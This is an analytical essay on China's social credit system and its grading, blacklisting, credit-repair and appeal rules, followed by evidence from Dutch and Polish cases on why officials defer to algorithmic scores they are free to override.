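Zhou warns that a single finding of smuggling or of an export control violation can lead directly to the blacklist. This is true if a court imposes a criminal punishment, but a single administrative penalty for smuggling puts the firm only in the dishonest tier. Customs treats the matter as serious on that ground only if the firm receives at least two such penalties within a year. The difference is considerable for a company that trades abroad, because the blacklist brings restrictions from agencies other than customs.

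Before customs assigns either of the two lowest tiers, it must tell the firm the grounds in writing and consider any reply that arrives within five working days. The 2026 plan requires nothing similar before a department issues a D. Customs can sometimes act on suspicion. If the police open a criminal investigation into a certified firm for a customs offence, customs automatically suspends the firm's privileges until the investigation ends. In an administrative investigation, the announcement says customs "may" suspend them, which leaves the decision to an officer.

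### How one finding reaches many agencies

Joint punishment means that several agencies restrict a party because one agency or court has listed it. *Rule of Trust* (Chen, Lin and Liu, 2018) describes the arrangement. An authority records a breach, puts the party on its blacklist, and then passes the list to a national information-sharing platform. The platform has operated since October 2015, and by 2018 it connected 37 ministries and commissions and also local governments. Each of these bodies can impose restrictions in its own field.

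The blacklist of people who defy court judgments is the clearest example. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court required courts nationwide to compile such lists and share them with government departments, financial regulators, banks and trade associations. If someone on the list is a government official, the court also informs their employer. When a company breaks the rules, an agency's blacklist can name its legal representative and the employees directly responsible as well as the company itself.

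A national list limits which restrictions agencies may use. gmt8press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reports that the latest edition, from April 2026, contains 14 punitive measures. According to CMS's summary, the measures in the 2025 edition included bans on entering a market, exclusion from government procurement, loss of public funds and preferential policies, and closer supervision. Each measure is based on an existing law or policy document.

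The agencies that impose these restrictions generally do not re-examine the original facts. Much milder listings spread in the same way. Suppose a trading company moves to a new office and forgets to register the address. The market regulator cannot reach the company at the old address and puts it on its list of abnormal operations. Under the March announcement, customs then puts the company on its own abnormal list without visiting either address. While the company is on this list, customs will not raise its tier. Once the company has sorted out the address with the market regulator, it must still apply to customs to leave the second list.

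Being blacklisted can also lower a company's grades. If customs blacklists a furniture importer after a court punishes it for smuggling, the importer gets a D in the national comprehensive evaluation, and no sector regulator can then give it an A. CMS adds that a company on one authority's blacklist loses its place on every redlist, the official term for a list of firms with excellent records. It gives the example of a company that the tax authority had redlisted before customs blacklisted it. Tax officials could not keep the furniture importer on their redlist even if they knew it had paid its taxes perfectly for years.

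Agencies have good reasons to rely on each other's findings. A court has already heard both sides in a debt case, and it would be wasteful for the railway, the land office and the procurement bureau each to hear it again. If they did, they might reach contradictory conclusions, or a well-connected debtor might persuade one of them to overlook the debt. Many governments similarly bar firms convicted of fraud from public contracts. This reliance is most reasonable when the earlier finding is relevant to the later decision. A conviction for customs fraud is more relevant to whether officers should trust a firm's next declaration than to whether the firm may bid to repair a school roof, but an official who only applies the restriction has no reason to consider the difference.

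Chen and colleagues object that joint punishment adds penalties to those the law already prescribes, and that the total can be out of proportion to the offence. The objection is convincing where several agencies act on a moderate violation, because each considers only its own measure. A procurement bureau may think its two-year ban is mild, and a land office and a funding agency may think the same of their own restrictions, but the three together may bankrupt the firm without anyone having decided that bankruptcy is the right penalty. The objection is weaker for someone who can pay a court debt but refuses, since that person can end the restrictions by paying.

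Agencies pass on errors along with correct findings. If the first agency confused two companies with similar names, every later agency repeats the mistake. A firm can complain to Credit China, but the review there is limited to matters such as whether the record matches the original decision. The firm has to persuade the authority that made the finding, even if many other agencies are acting on it.

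### How inspections create the records behind the grades

Chen and Grossklags describe algorithmic regulation as a control loop in which officials record conduct and reward or punish it, and people change their conduct in response. A firm's record gets worse if inspectors visit more often, because each visit is another chance to find something wrong. In this respect the loop differs from a thermostat, which works in a similar way but doesn't make a room colder by measuring it more often.

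Suppose two firms are equally careful, and each visit to either has an independent 20 per cent chance of ending in a fine. Inspectors visit one firm once a year and the other four times a year. After two years, the period for which Hebei's draft counts most records, the first firm has a 64 per cent chance of having no fines (0.8²), while the second has a chance of about 17 per cent (0.8⁸).

| After two years | One visit a year | Four visits a year |
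| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 2 | 8 |
| Average number of fines | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Chance of a clean record | 64% | 17% |
| Average fines per visit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the last row reflects how the firms behave, and a scoring table that counts fines leaves it out.

The difference sustains itself once grades determine the number of visits. Imagine a regulator with two grades. A firm with no fines this year gets a B and one visit next year, while a firm with any fine gets a C and four visits. All the firms behave identically, with the same 20 per cent chance of a fine per visit. A B firm then has a 20 per cent chance of dropping to a C, and a C firm has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, of remaining there. If c is the share of firms with a C in the long run, then:

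c = 0.2(1 − c) + 0.59c

This gives c ≈ 0.33, so about a third of the firms have a C at any given time, although none is worse than the others. If inspectors visited every firm once a year, the share would be a fifth. A firm that drops to a C stays there for about 2.4 years on average, compared with 1.25 years if it were still visited once a year.

The regulator's statistics would seem to justify the grades, since C firms would average 0.8 fines a year and B firms 0.2. An official could wrongly conclude from these accurate figures that C firms break the law four times as often, and would notice the mistake only by dividing the fines by the number of visits.

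Real firms may respond to inspections, which would weaken the loop. A factory that expects four visits a year has good reason to repair its pipes. But for the firm with four visits to be no more likely to be fined in a year than the firm with one, its chance of a fine per visit would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. China's customs rules also weaken the loop, because a firm classed as dishonest returns to regular treatment after a year without another serious enough violation, and the smallest penalties do not affect a firm's tier. Giving credit for clean inspections, as well as deducting points for bad ones, would also reduce the bias.

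Published grades cannot show how strong the loop is in China, because they do not show how many inspections each record is based on. A regulator could find out by sending some of its inspectors to firms chosen at random, regardless of grade. If they found violations at 40 per cent of the C firms and 10 per cent of the B firms, the grades would be useful for deciding which firms to inspect. If they found violations at 20 per cent of both, the C firms would have lower grades only because they had been inspected more often.

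## What Chinese officials still decide

Every fine in a firm's credit record results from an official's decision to impose it. The inspector in the burst pipe case had alternatives to a fine. China's Administrative Penalty Law tells authorities not to penalise a minor violation that the offender corrected in time and that did no harm, and it lets them excuse a first violation with minor consequences. An inspector who has seen the pipe and the stream below it is well placed to judge whether the leak did any harm.

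Since April 2026, this choice has also affected how long the public can see the record. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Measures for the Management of Credit Repair* (2025), which replaced trial rules from 2023, sort negative records into three classes.

| Class | Typical records | How long the Credit China website shows them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Warnings, small fines, penalties under the simplified procedure, entries on lists of abnormal operations | Normally not at all, and never for more than 3 months |
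| Ordinary | Larger fines, confiscation of illegal property | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fines, suspended or revoked licences, orders to close, blacklisting | 1 to 3 years |

The manufacturer's customers will probably never read about the pipe if the inspector gives a warning, but they can read about it for at least three months if the inspector imposes a larger fine. Each sector regulator decides how big a fine must be to count as "larger" or "very large", so ministry officials make part of this choice in advance for every inspector in the country. In principle, the website doesn't show individuals' negative records.

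### From a finding to a blacklist

Blacklisting requires a further decision. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules, the main ground for listing debtors is that they can carry out a judgment but refuse to. The court therefore has to distinguish a restaurant owner who has nothing left to sell from one who has moved the money to a cousin's account, even if both owe the same amount. A table of points could not make this distinction. Other grounds, such as failing to declare assets, require less interpretation.

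New rules for the market regulator's blacklist took effect on July 15, 2026. According to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), the officials who handled a case impose a relatively severe penalty and determine whether the case matches one of the circumstances in the rules. If it does, they notify the authority responsible for credit supervision, which puts the firm on the list. One new circumstance is that a firm has hidden or falsified information it must publish, but someone must judge the matter serious for it to count.

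This division of labour could give the firm a second opinion if the credit supervisors read the case file, since they may notice that an annual report contained a typing error rather than fraud. But according to the summary of the rules, the officials who imposed the penalty are responsible for matching the case to the listed circumstances. The credit supervisors are therefore more likely to enter the name they received without judging the case again.

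### What may go on record, and what may follow

The central government has repeatedly narrowed what officials may do with credit records. In July 2019 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission said cities could use personal scores for rewards but not for punishment. The State Council's Guiding Opinions of late 2020 confined blacklists to grounds in central law and policy, and called for national lists of what agencies may record and which sanctions they may impose.

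The commission and the central bank published the 2025 edition of both lists in their *Notice on the National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information and National Basic List of Sanctions* (2025). The catalogue names about 40 blacklists, in fields from food safety to after-school tutoring. Public bodies may not put anything outside the catalogue on a credit record unless a law, a regulation or central policy provides for it. An inspector can't, for example, record as credit information that a factory owner is rude to the neighbours. According to gmt8press, the April 2026 edition still has 13 categories of information and 14 sanctions, so the basic structure has probably not changed.

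The 2025 notice divides the 14 sanctions into three groups. Sanctions in the first group, such as bans on entering a market, holding certain posts, leaving the country or buying luxuries, reduce a party's rights or add to its duties. Public bodies may not create others of this kind. Many of these sanctions depend on a finding about the particular case. For example, a bidder who colluded with rivals loses the right to tender only if the circumstances were serious.

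The second group consists of "management measures", such as limiting a party's access to publicly funded projects, honours and preferential policies, or inspecting it more closely. The third consists of measures that private organisations take themselves, such as lending more cautiously.

The notice treats the management measures as taking away no rights, presumably because nobody has a right to a subsidy. This is legally reasonable, but a small manufacturer that misses out on a 500,000 yuan grant may suffer more than a debtor who can't book a flight. The strict limits apply to sanctions that usually follow a finding about what somebody did. The grades mostly affect subsidies, conveniences and inspections, where the limits are looser.

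Local legislatures can also add sanctions of either kind through their own regulations. In *Social Credit System in China*, Kuo (2024) counted 20 provincial governments that had introduced social credit laws. A manufacturer with plants in two provinces may therefore face a restriction in one province that doesn't apply in the other.

### How much of the system is automated

Researchers who studied the system closely before 2024 found little automation. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021), a report for the German research institute MERICS, found that the government had concentrated on digital files of legal compliance, and that departments had trouble sharing even this data. It called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects, because it relied heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions. In *China's digital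 paradox*, Brussee described the system as "almost entirely driven by humans" and simple digital tools. Reporting for The Wire China (2023) called it "more dysfunctional than dystopian". Brussee's later book, *Social Credit*, also documents a fragmented system, according to 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Vincent Brussee* (2023).

These descriptions are a few years old, and the State Council has since ordered departments to share more data and regrade firms at least once a year. But under the 2026 rules, officials still decide on penalties, blacklisting and most credit repair, and nothing in the rules suggests that computers now determine whether a firm has committed a violation such as polluting a river.

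The researchers were mainly correcting the idea that an artificial intelligence watches and rates every Chinese citizen, and they do this convincingly. Their evidence is weaker against the concern that grades displace officials' judgement, since a department staffed by people and using little technology can still refuse every firm graded C.

City scores affect fewer people than their fame suggests. About a fifth of Xiamen's population had signed up for the Egret score by July 2026, though the share in Hangzhou is much higher. Registration figures don't show how much weight officials give the scores, since a resident may register only to avoid hospital queues.

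### Discretion in City Z

If people still make most of the decisions, they may make them arbitrarily. The MERICS report warned that relying on human decisions leaves room for personal and political influence. A firm might then have more to fear from the officials who decide what goes into a formula than from the formula's rigidity.

The most detailed evidence comes from Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*. Between September and November 2020 they interviewed 23 people in "City Z", an unnamed city on China's east coast: six officials working on social credit, eleven residents, five scholars and a reporter. They also observed work at the city's planning and data agencies. They expected an advanced system because the central government had chosen City Z as a model for social credit. By the time of the study, 667 government units had uploaded 1.26 billion items of data to a shared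 platform, but large gaps remained. The city couldn't order the courts, customs or tax office to hand over data because they answered to higher levels of government. The police did answer to the city, but when its statistics bureau needed their data for the census, it found they had uploaded none.

Officials in City Z built the parts of the system that were least likely to get them into trouble. They made the most progress with scoring businesses, because the government had inspected businesses for years and they could copy existing schemes. The city already had evaluations and personnel files for civil servants and barely had to change them. It did the least to score residents. An official at the city's planning agency explained that "categorizing people into different levels is sure to encounter great resistance". An official in another city, City W, asked the researchers to work out what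 "credit" meant and tell him.

The city's ratings of private schools show that a score can include a good deal of human judgement. The education bureau first checked a school's documents, for example whether its insurance payments matched its number of employees and whether its foreign teachers had work permits. A team of experts then visited the school, talked to its head and staff, and gave it a separate rating. The bureau averaged the two results and awarded one of five grades. A school that got 60 for its documents because it filed some of them late, and 90 from the experts, would end up with 75. The experts could learn why the documents were late and take the reason into account, which nobody does when a firm's grade comes from a database of penalties. But this method costs far more than adding up records, and few governments could use it for millions of firms.

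Other practices look more arbitrary. Some counties and districts within City Z's metropolitan area worked with telephone companies to give blacklisted business owners a ringtone announcing that they were deadbeats. During the pandemic, police entered the names of people who had "spread rumours" online, and the platform deducted points from their scores. When one of them later went to a government office and the clerk typed in their name, the screen highlighted the bad record, and the person might not get the document they had come for. By then, the commission had said that personal scores were not to be used for punishment.

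The rumour cases raise both worries. A police officer decided, perhaps unfairly, what counted as a rumour. The clerk could in theory have ignored the warning on the screen, but could not find out what the person had written or whether it was false. The later catalogue should make such cases rarer, since an agency now generally needs a formal basis, such as an administrative penalty, before it can record someone's conduct.

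One city and six officials can't represent the whole country, and the interviews took place before the Guiding Opinions and long before the 2026 plan. Tsai and colleagues also mostly describe discretion over which schemes to build and how. An official who decides that schools need a rating and chooses its indicators has a lot of freedom, but the official who later receives the schools' grades may have very little. Scores can therefore prevail over judgement in individual cases even where local officials have this kind of discretion.

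### Political connections in Zhejiang

Scores may also reflect favouritism. Lin and Milhaupt found that politically connected firms score slightly higher. They collected the scores of all 531 Zhejiang companies listed on China's domestic exchanges, as of July 1, 2021. They could trace the careers of directors and chief executives at 414 of these companies, and counted a firm as connected if at least one of these people had held a government or Party post at the level of division head or above. By this measure, 54 per cent of the firms were connected.

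They then used regression analysis, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with the score when the others stay the same. Unsurprisingly, firms with more debt scored lower. Neither state ownership nor the share of independent directors on the board made a clear difference once the other characteristics were included. Firms that had written a role for the Communist Party into their charters did not score higher either, although one might have expected them to if officials simply rewarded loyalty.

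The distribution of scores helps explain why connections could still matter. Nearly three quarters of the 531 firms had the top grade, "excellent", and only 11 fell into the two lowest. At least half had full marks for compliance, which accounts for 450 of the 1,000 points. A firm with full marks under every other heading still needs 35 points for social responsibility to reach 850, the cut-off for the top grade.

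The firms averaged about 71 of the 185 points for social responsibility. They earned little more than 1 per cent of the points available for charity. Nearly all their points came from government awards and places on redlists, which officials grant. Connected firms might get more of these because a former colleague does them a favour, because they know which awards exist and how to apply, or because they really do more to deserve them. The scores don't show which of these explanations apply, or whether small private firms with no listed shares face the same pattern.

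If favours do play a part, the score hides them. Suppose a mayor gives an award to a friend's company, and the award raises the company's score from 840 to 870 points. An official in another department who knew about the friendship might discount the award, but one who sees only an "excellent" grade has no reason to. Ending officials' discretion over subsidies would not solve this, because the mayor would still decide who gets the award. The central government does try to use the same system to make public bodies keep their promises. Under the 2025 Opinions, a department that breaks its promises to investors or suppliers gets a bad record and loses access to some public funds.

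### Applying for credit repair

If the manufacturer's fine counts as a larger one, the firm must wait three months from the date of the penalty decision before it can apply to have the fine removed from its record. It applies through Credit China, submitting a receipt for the fine, evidence that it has replaced the pipe, and a public pledge that its documents are genuine and that it will accept the consequences if it breaks the pledge.

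The environmental authority that fined the firm decides the application, under the principle that whoever made the finding handles the repair. The Credit China website forwards the papers to the authority, which has three working days to accept the application or reject it as incomplete, and must ask for all missing items at once. Once it accepts, it has seven working days to decide. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* sums up the timetable as "10 plus 10", because the authority can take ten more working days over a complex case or one that needs checking. If it refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees, Credit China stops showing and sharing the record, and departments must update the firm's grades and lift any restrictions that depended on the record.

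The authority must judge whether the firm has really corrected the violation, and may want to send somebody to inspect the new pipe. The other main conditions concern time, payment and paperwork, not the reason for the violation. A firm that deliberately dumped waste at night and received a fine of the same class can apply after the same three months with much the same documents. An official who suspects that the firm will dump waste again has no ground for refusal under the measures, unless the rules for that sector add one.

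This limit on officials' judgement protects firms. The measures give any party that meets the conditions a right to credit repair, except where a law or central policy rules it out. That right would offer little protection if it depended on an official's opinion of the firm's character. An official with a grudge can still delay a case by calling it complex, but only by ten working days.

Officials have more freedom when they suspect dishonesty in the application. If the authority finds that the firm submitted false documents, that its pledge was seriously untrue or that it deliberately broke the pledge, Credit China shows this for three years, and the firm can't repair the original record during that time. A firm that tries to repair the record of an ordinary fine could therefore end up with one that lasts at least three times as long. The environmental authority again decides whether the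 firm broke its pledge deliberately or its new pipe failed.

Companies in bankruptcy restructuring can have their bad records hidden more quickly. Once a court has approved a rescue plan, a company can ask the authority to hide the records while it carries out the plan, and the authority must do so within ten working days. The authority should hide no more than necessary, and it must make the records visible again if the plan fails. Without this rule, lenders and customers could still see the old penalties, and the company might lose the loans and contracts it needs to recover.

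The central bank went further and removed officials from the decision. Its *Notice on Implementing the One-Time Credit Repair Policy* (2025) applied to its register of financial credit, which is separate from the public credit system. It covered overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025, and the bank hid the record of any that the borrower had fully repaid by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply, and no official considered whether they had fallen behind through illness, unemployment or carelessness. The bank's credit centre processed all eligible records together. A borrower who still found an eligible record on display could ask for a check, which the centre had to complete within 30 days.

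This worked well for helping people who had fallen behind during the pandemic and then paid. Someone who didn't know how to apply, or was too embarrassed to, got the same relief as someone with a lawyer. An automatic rule has fewer disadvantages when it can only help people and its mistakes are easy to correct.

### Objecting to a fine, a record or a grade

A firm that disagrees with its treatment has to choose the right procedure, since each covers a different decision.

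| What the firm disputes | Who reviews it | Time limit under the credit rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fine itself | A body that reconsiders administrative decisions, or a court | None; other laws set the timetable |
| The displayed record, or a refused repair | The authority that made the finding | Seven working days after accepting the objection, with extensions |
| The grade | The department that issued it | "Promptly" |

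If the environmental authority refuses to repair the manufacturer's record, the firm can object to the authority directly or through the Credit China website, which must pass the objection on to the authority within one working day. The authority then reviews its own refusal, and the repair measures don't require a different official to do the review. The authority must warn the firm before taking longer than seven working days, but the measures set no maximum for the extension. Objections to grades work the same way under the State Council's 2026 plan, according to the translation published by Backer.

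Self-review works well enough for simple errors. If Credit China shows a fine that belongs to another firm with a similar name, the authority that imposed it has the file and can correct the mistake in minutes. Self-review works less well when the dispute is about judgement, because an official who decided that the new pipe was inadequate is unlikely to think otherwise unless the firm produces new evidence. Debtors on the courts' blacklist have better protection because they can take a rejected objection to the next higher court.

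The firm can get an outside decision by challenging the fine, but the record normally stays on display during the challenge unless the reconsideration body or the court finds that enforcement of the penalty should stop. If the fine would be visible for at most a year and the lawsuit takes eight months, the record will have been displayed for two thirds of the maximum period by the time the firm wins. The firm can probably clear its record faster by paying the fine and applying for repair after three months, even if the inspector was wrong.

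None of these procedures helps the manufacturer much in the burst pipe case. It broke the rule, so a court would probably uphold the fine. Credit China shows the fine correctly, and the department that issued the C grade followed its published table, so an objection to either the record or the grade would fail. The firm's complaint is that its record, though accurate, gives a misleading impression of how it would use a subsidy. Until the firm can repair the record, only the official deciding on the subsidy can act on that complaint. That official is free to depart from the grade but may prefer to follow it.

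## Why officials follow scores they are free to reject

Officials often have a good reason to follow a score they are free to reject, because the score is usually right. If nine out of ten firms with a C would waste a subsidy, an official with ten minutes for each file will do fairly well by refusing them all, although the tenth firm loses a subsidy it would have used well. It is harder to explain why officials also follow a score when they have evidence against it, or could find some by opening the file. The cause matters because an official who trusts computers too much has a different problem from one who has no time to read, even if both refuse the same firms.

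### Trust in the computer

The best known explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes people as having limited attention and using the machine's recommendation as a shortcut instead of gathering information. They also find it easy to pass responsibility for the outcome to the machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people give a computer's advice too little weight. Which is more likely to dominate depends on the type of task and the level of automation.

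*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias in public decisions. Participants read a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led the first group to follow the prediction more often, but this did not happen in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no automation bias either.

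The samples were large and the result held three times, which is strong evidence against the idea that people defer to an algorithm simply because it is one. It doesn't show that they treat advice critically, because participants who followed both the algorithm and the expert far too readily would have produced the same result. The experimenters also showed everyone the contrary evidence. An official who sees only a firm's name and its C rating has to look for the burst pipe, and the experiments did not test whether people do so.

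In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teachers' ethnic background and found a different bias. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, because people adopt the advice that fits a stereotype and are more sceptical of the rest.

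The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had treated many families of foreign origin as fraudsters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That seems plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in training or caution, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

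Researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which uses data to recommend where police should direct their attention. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, but did not follow the system blindly. Experience may therefore help an officer catch a bad recommendation, but a prejudiced officer will probably keep the recommendations that confirm the prejudice.

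Selective adherence is hard to detect from the number of overrides. Suppose a scoring error gives a C to 100 sound firms, and 50 of them belong to owners from a region whose people the official distrusts. The official overrides the grade for 10 of those 50 firms and for 30 of the other 50. Of the 60 sound firms that the official still refuses, 40 belong to the distrusted group, but an auditor who counted 40 overrides might conclude that the official was exercising independent judgement.

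More recent experiments with officials have studied related questions. *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients* (2025) used a choice experiment to study when civil servants would hand contact with clients over to AI, and linked their choices more to a wish to serve the public than to a wish to save themselves effort. That is a different question from whether they would follow an AI's advice on a client's case. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), a trial registered in June, comes closer to that question. It randomly assigns participants to scenarios with different management styles and descriptions of the AI, to see how these affect the decisions of officials who deal with citizens. The registry entry gives no results. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still lists automation bias and selective adherence among the risks of AI in government that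 need more research.

Deference to machines is also far from universal outside the laboratory. Judges and child-welfare screeners often depart from the scores they receive. Automation bias may well explain some of what officials do, but it is a weak explanation for an office where almost nobody departs from a score. The conditions officials work under probably explain more.

### Too many cases to disagree with the computer

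Reading a file and explaining a decision both take time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on decision aids, and *Computer Says No* cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have less to keep in mind. Poland in effect ran an unplanned five-year trial of this in its employment offices.

From 2014 to 2019, software sorted Poland's registered unemployed into three groups. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs how the software worked from its questionnaire, internal ministry documents and interviews with twelve people involved in creating it. When planning began in 2012, more than two million people were out of work, and local employment offices had little money and too few staff. In 2011 the offices had placed fewer than 13%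 of registered unemployed people in a training scheme, subsidised job or similar programme. Many people had registered only to get free public health insurance, which added to the clerks' caseloads.

The group, or "profile", determined what help a person could get. People in profile I, whom the ministry considered easiest to employ, mostly got help finding vacancies. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of support, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they failed to cooperate. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but they had no access to the regular programmes, and the special programmes open to them hardly existed in practice.

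The software used 24 questions to assign a profile. It answered eight from data already on file, such as age and education, and a clerk entered answers to the other 16 during an interview. Each answer, or combination of answers, scored from 0 to 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. It then recommended a profile, but the clerk made the final decision.

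Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) report in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that clerks changed the recommended profile in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Agreeing with the computer was easier because clerks had to justify a profile only if it differed from the computer's. Suppose a clerk interviews 25 people a day and has time to write only one justification. The clerk can then reject the computer's profile in at most 4 per cent of cases, whether the software is wrong about two people a day or ten.

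Workload was one of several influences on how clerks supervised the software. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of factors: policy, the organisation of the offices, the clerks' professionalism and the technology itself. For instance, the ministry kept the formula secret, so a clerk who disagreed with a profile could not tell which answers had produced it. The evidence doesn't show how many more profiles the clerks would have changed with twice as much time.

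The 4 per cent also leaves out some disagreement, because clerks sometimes influenced the result through the answers they entered, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note. One question asked for a person's main reason for registering and allowed only one answer. If a woman wanted both a job and health insurance, a clerk who thought she needed training could enter the answer that was more likely to put her in profile II, and would then have no need to override the computer. This restored some of the clerks' discretion, but it left no record of their reasons, and a clerk could use it just as easily against someone they disliked.

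Even a clerk with plenty of time would have had trouble judging whether a profile was right. The law required help that was "appropriate" to a person's needs, and regulations listed fifteen factors without saying how much each should count. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and expected this to affect hundreds of thousands of people. The ministry made no statistical estimate of anyone's needs or chances of finding a job, so a clerk who accepted a profile as an expert assessment was often carrying out a decision about how to divide the budget.

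The formula did not reliably produce those shares. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, counted 2 per cent of the unemployed in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. Some of the questions were also odd. One asked people what they could do to improve their chances of finding work, and the possible answers included taking a job without a contract. Polish law requires a written employment contract, yet the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of the right attitude.

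The government withdrew the profiling in 2019 because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that parliament should have specified in a statute what personal data the software could use, instead of leaving this to a minister's regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that unemployed people had no right to learn how the computer had assessed them, challenge the result or demand that a person intervene, though this problem was not the basis of the ruling. A clerk sat with each of them during the interview, but few clerks changed the computer's recommendation.

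### A warning without a reason

The Dutch officials who checked claims for childcare benefit often had less to go on than the Polish clerks, who at least knew the answers that went into the formula. Parents receive this benefit in advance, based on their expected income and childcare costs. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model, trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, to give each new application a risk score. Staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

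An official who sees only a high score has trouble clearing a file. If the warning gave a reason, such as "the declared hours exceed the opening hours of the nursery", the official could telephone the nursery, learn that it had extended its hours and close the case. Without a reason, the official has to consider everything that could be wrong. Most files contain some flaw, such as a missing signature or an invoice that is off by 20 euros, and the official may mistake it for the cause of the high score. If the file contains no such flaw, the official still can't rule out that the score reflects a subtler problem.

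The official also cannot tell which facts the score already reflects. Suppose a mother explains that her income changed because she lost her job in May. Her explanation should reassure the official if the model had no data on job losses, but it should count for less if the model had that data and still gave her a high risk score. A cautious official who doesn't know which is true may give even a good explanation little weight.

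The way the model selected families for checks caused harm. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Two families with equally tidy paperwork could therefore have different chances of being investigated because one of them was foreign. The model also directed officials to particular families without giving them any way to see that the reason was bad.

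But the worst consequences of a check came from rules and decisions that had nothing to do with the model. The tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a family received 12,000 euros in a year and could not prove that it had paid the last 400 euros of its own share of the nursery's fees, the authority could reclaim the whole 12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it considered deliberately or grossly negligent, so some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros faster than they could afford.

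Some of the best-known cases began with a separate anti-fraud team, not a risk score. The team investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of their customers as a group. In one case, it stopped benefits for about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021.

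If the authority had reclaimed only what a family owed, a mistaken warning from the model would have caused most parents some worry and an afternoon of paperwork. Officials would still have ruined families, though perhaps different ones, if the authority had dropped the model but kept the all-or-nothing rule. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can direct officials towards people for a reason the officials never see. It is weaker evidence that officials followed the score because they lacked reasons, since it doesn't show how many more families they would have cleared if they had known why the model flagged each one.

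In the experiment with the Dutch police, some officers received an explanation with the recommendation and others did not. *'Just like I thought'* reports that the explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendation. An explanation may help only if the official can check it against something, as with the nursery's opening hours, and has time to do so.

Chinese officials can learn more about the reasons for a score than the Dutch officials could. Because the grading rules are public and Credit China shows penalties, an official can often work out that a C grade stems from an environmental fine for, say, a burst pipe, but not why the pipe burst.

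### Who takes the blame

Officials may also follow a score because they fear what will happen to them if they reject it and are wrong, even when they have the time, the file and a good argument against it. An official who believes a grade is probably misleading can still act on it out of rational self-interest.

Let p be the probability that the score is wrong in the case at hand. Let Lo be what it costs the official personally to override a score that turns out to be right, and Lf what it costs to follow one that turns out to be wrong. The expected costs are:

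Overriding: (1 − p) × Lo

Following: p × Lf

An official who cares only about these costs overrides when the second is larger than the first, which means when:

p > Lo / (Lo + Lf)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the official chooses whichever answer is more likely. The threshold rises quickly as one mistake becomes worse than the other.

| Cost of a wrong override (Lo) | Cost of wrongly following (Lf) | The official overrides only if the chance that the score is wrong exceeds |
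| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |

In the subsidy case, wrongly approving a firm could easily be nine times worse for the official than wrongly refusing one. If the official approves a firm with a C and the firm then goes bankrupt, an auditor will find the C in the file and ask why the official ignored it. If the official refuses a sound firm, the firm doesn't buy new machines, and nobody finds out what it would have done with them. If the firm complains, the official can point to the grade.

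Suppose the official has read about the burst pipe and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the C is misleading. The expected harm to the official is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from following the grade and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from overriding it, so the official refuses the subsidy. In 100 such cases, the official would refuse about 70 firms that deserved the money, despite believing each time that the firm probably deserved it.

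A duty to write reasons only for overrides, like the one in Poland, makes this worse. If writing them adds a loss of c to every override, correct or not, the threshold becomes (Lo + c) / (Lo + Lf). With Lo at 9, Lf at 1 and c at 0.5, the official needs to be 95 per cent sure that the score is wrong. Once c reaches 1, an official who considers only personal losses never overrides, because even a correct override is as bad for the official as following a wrong score.

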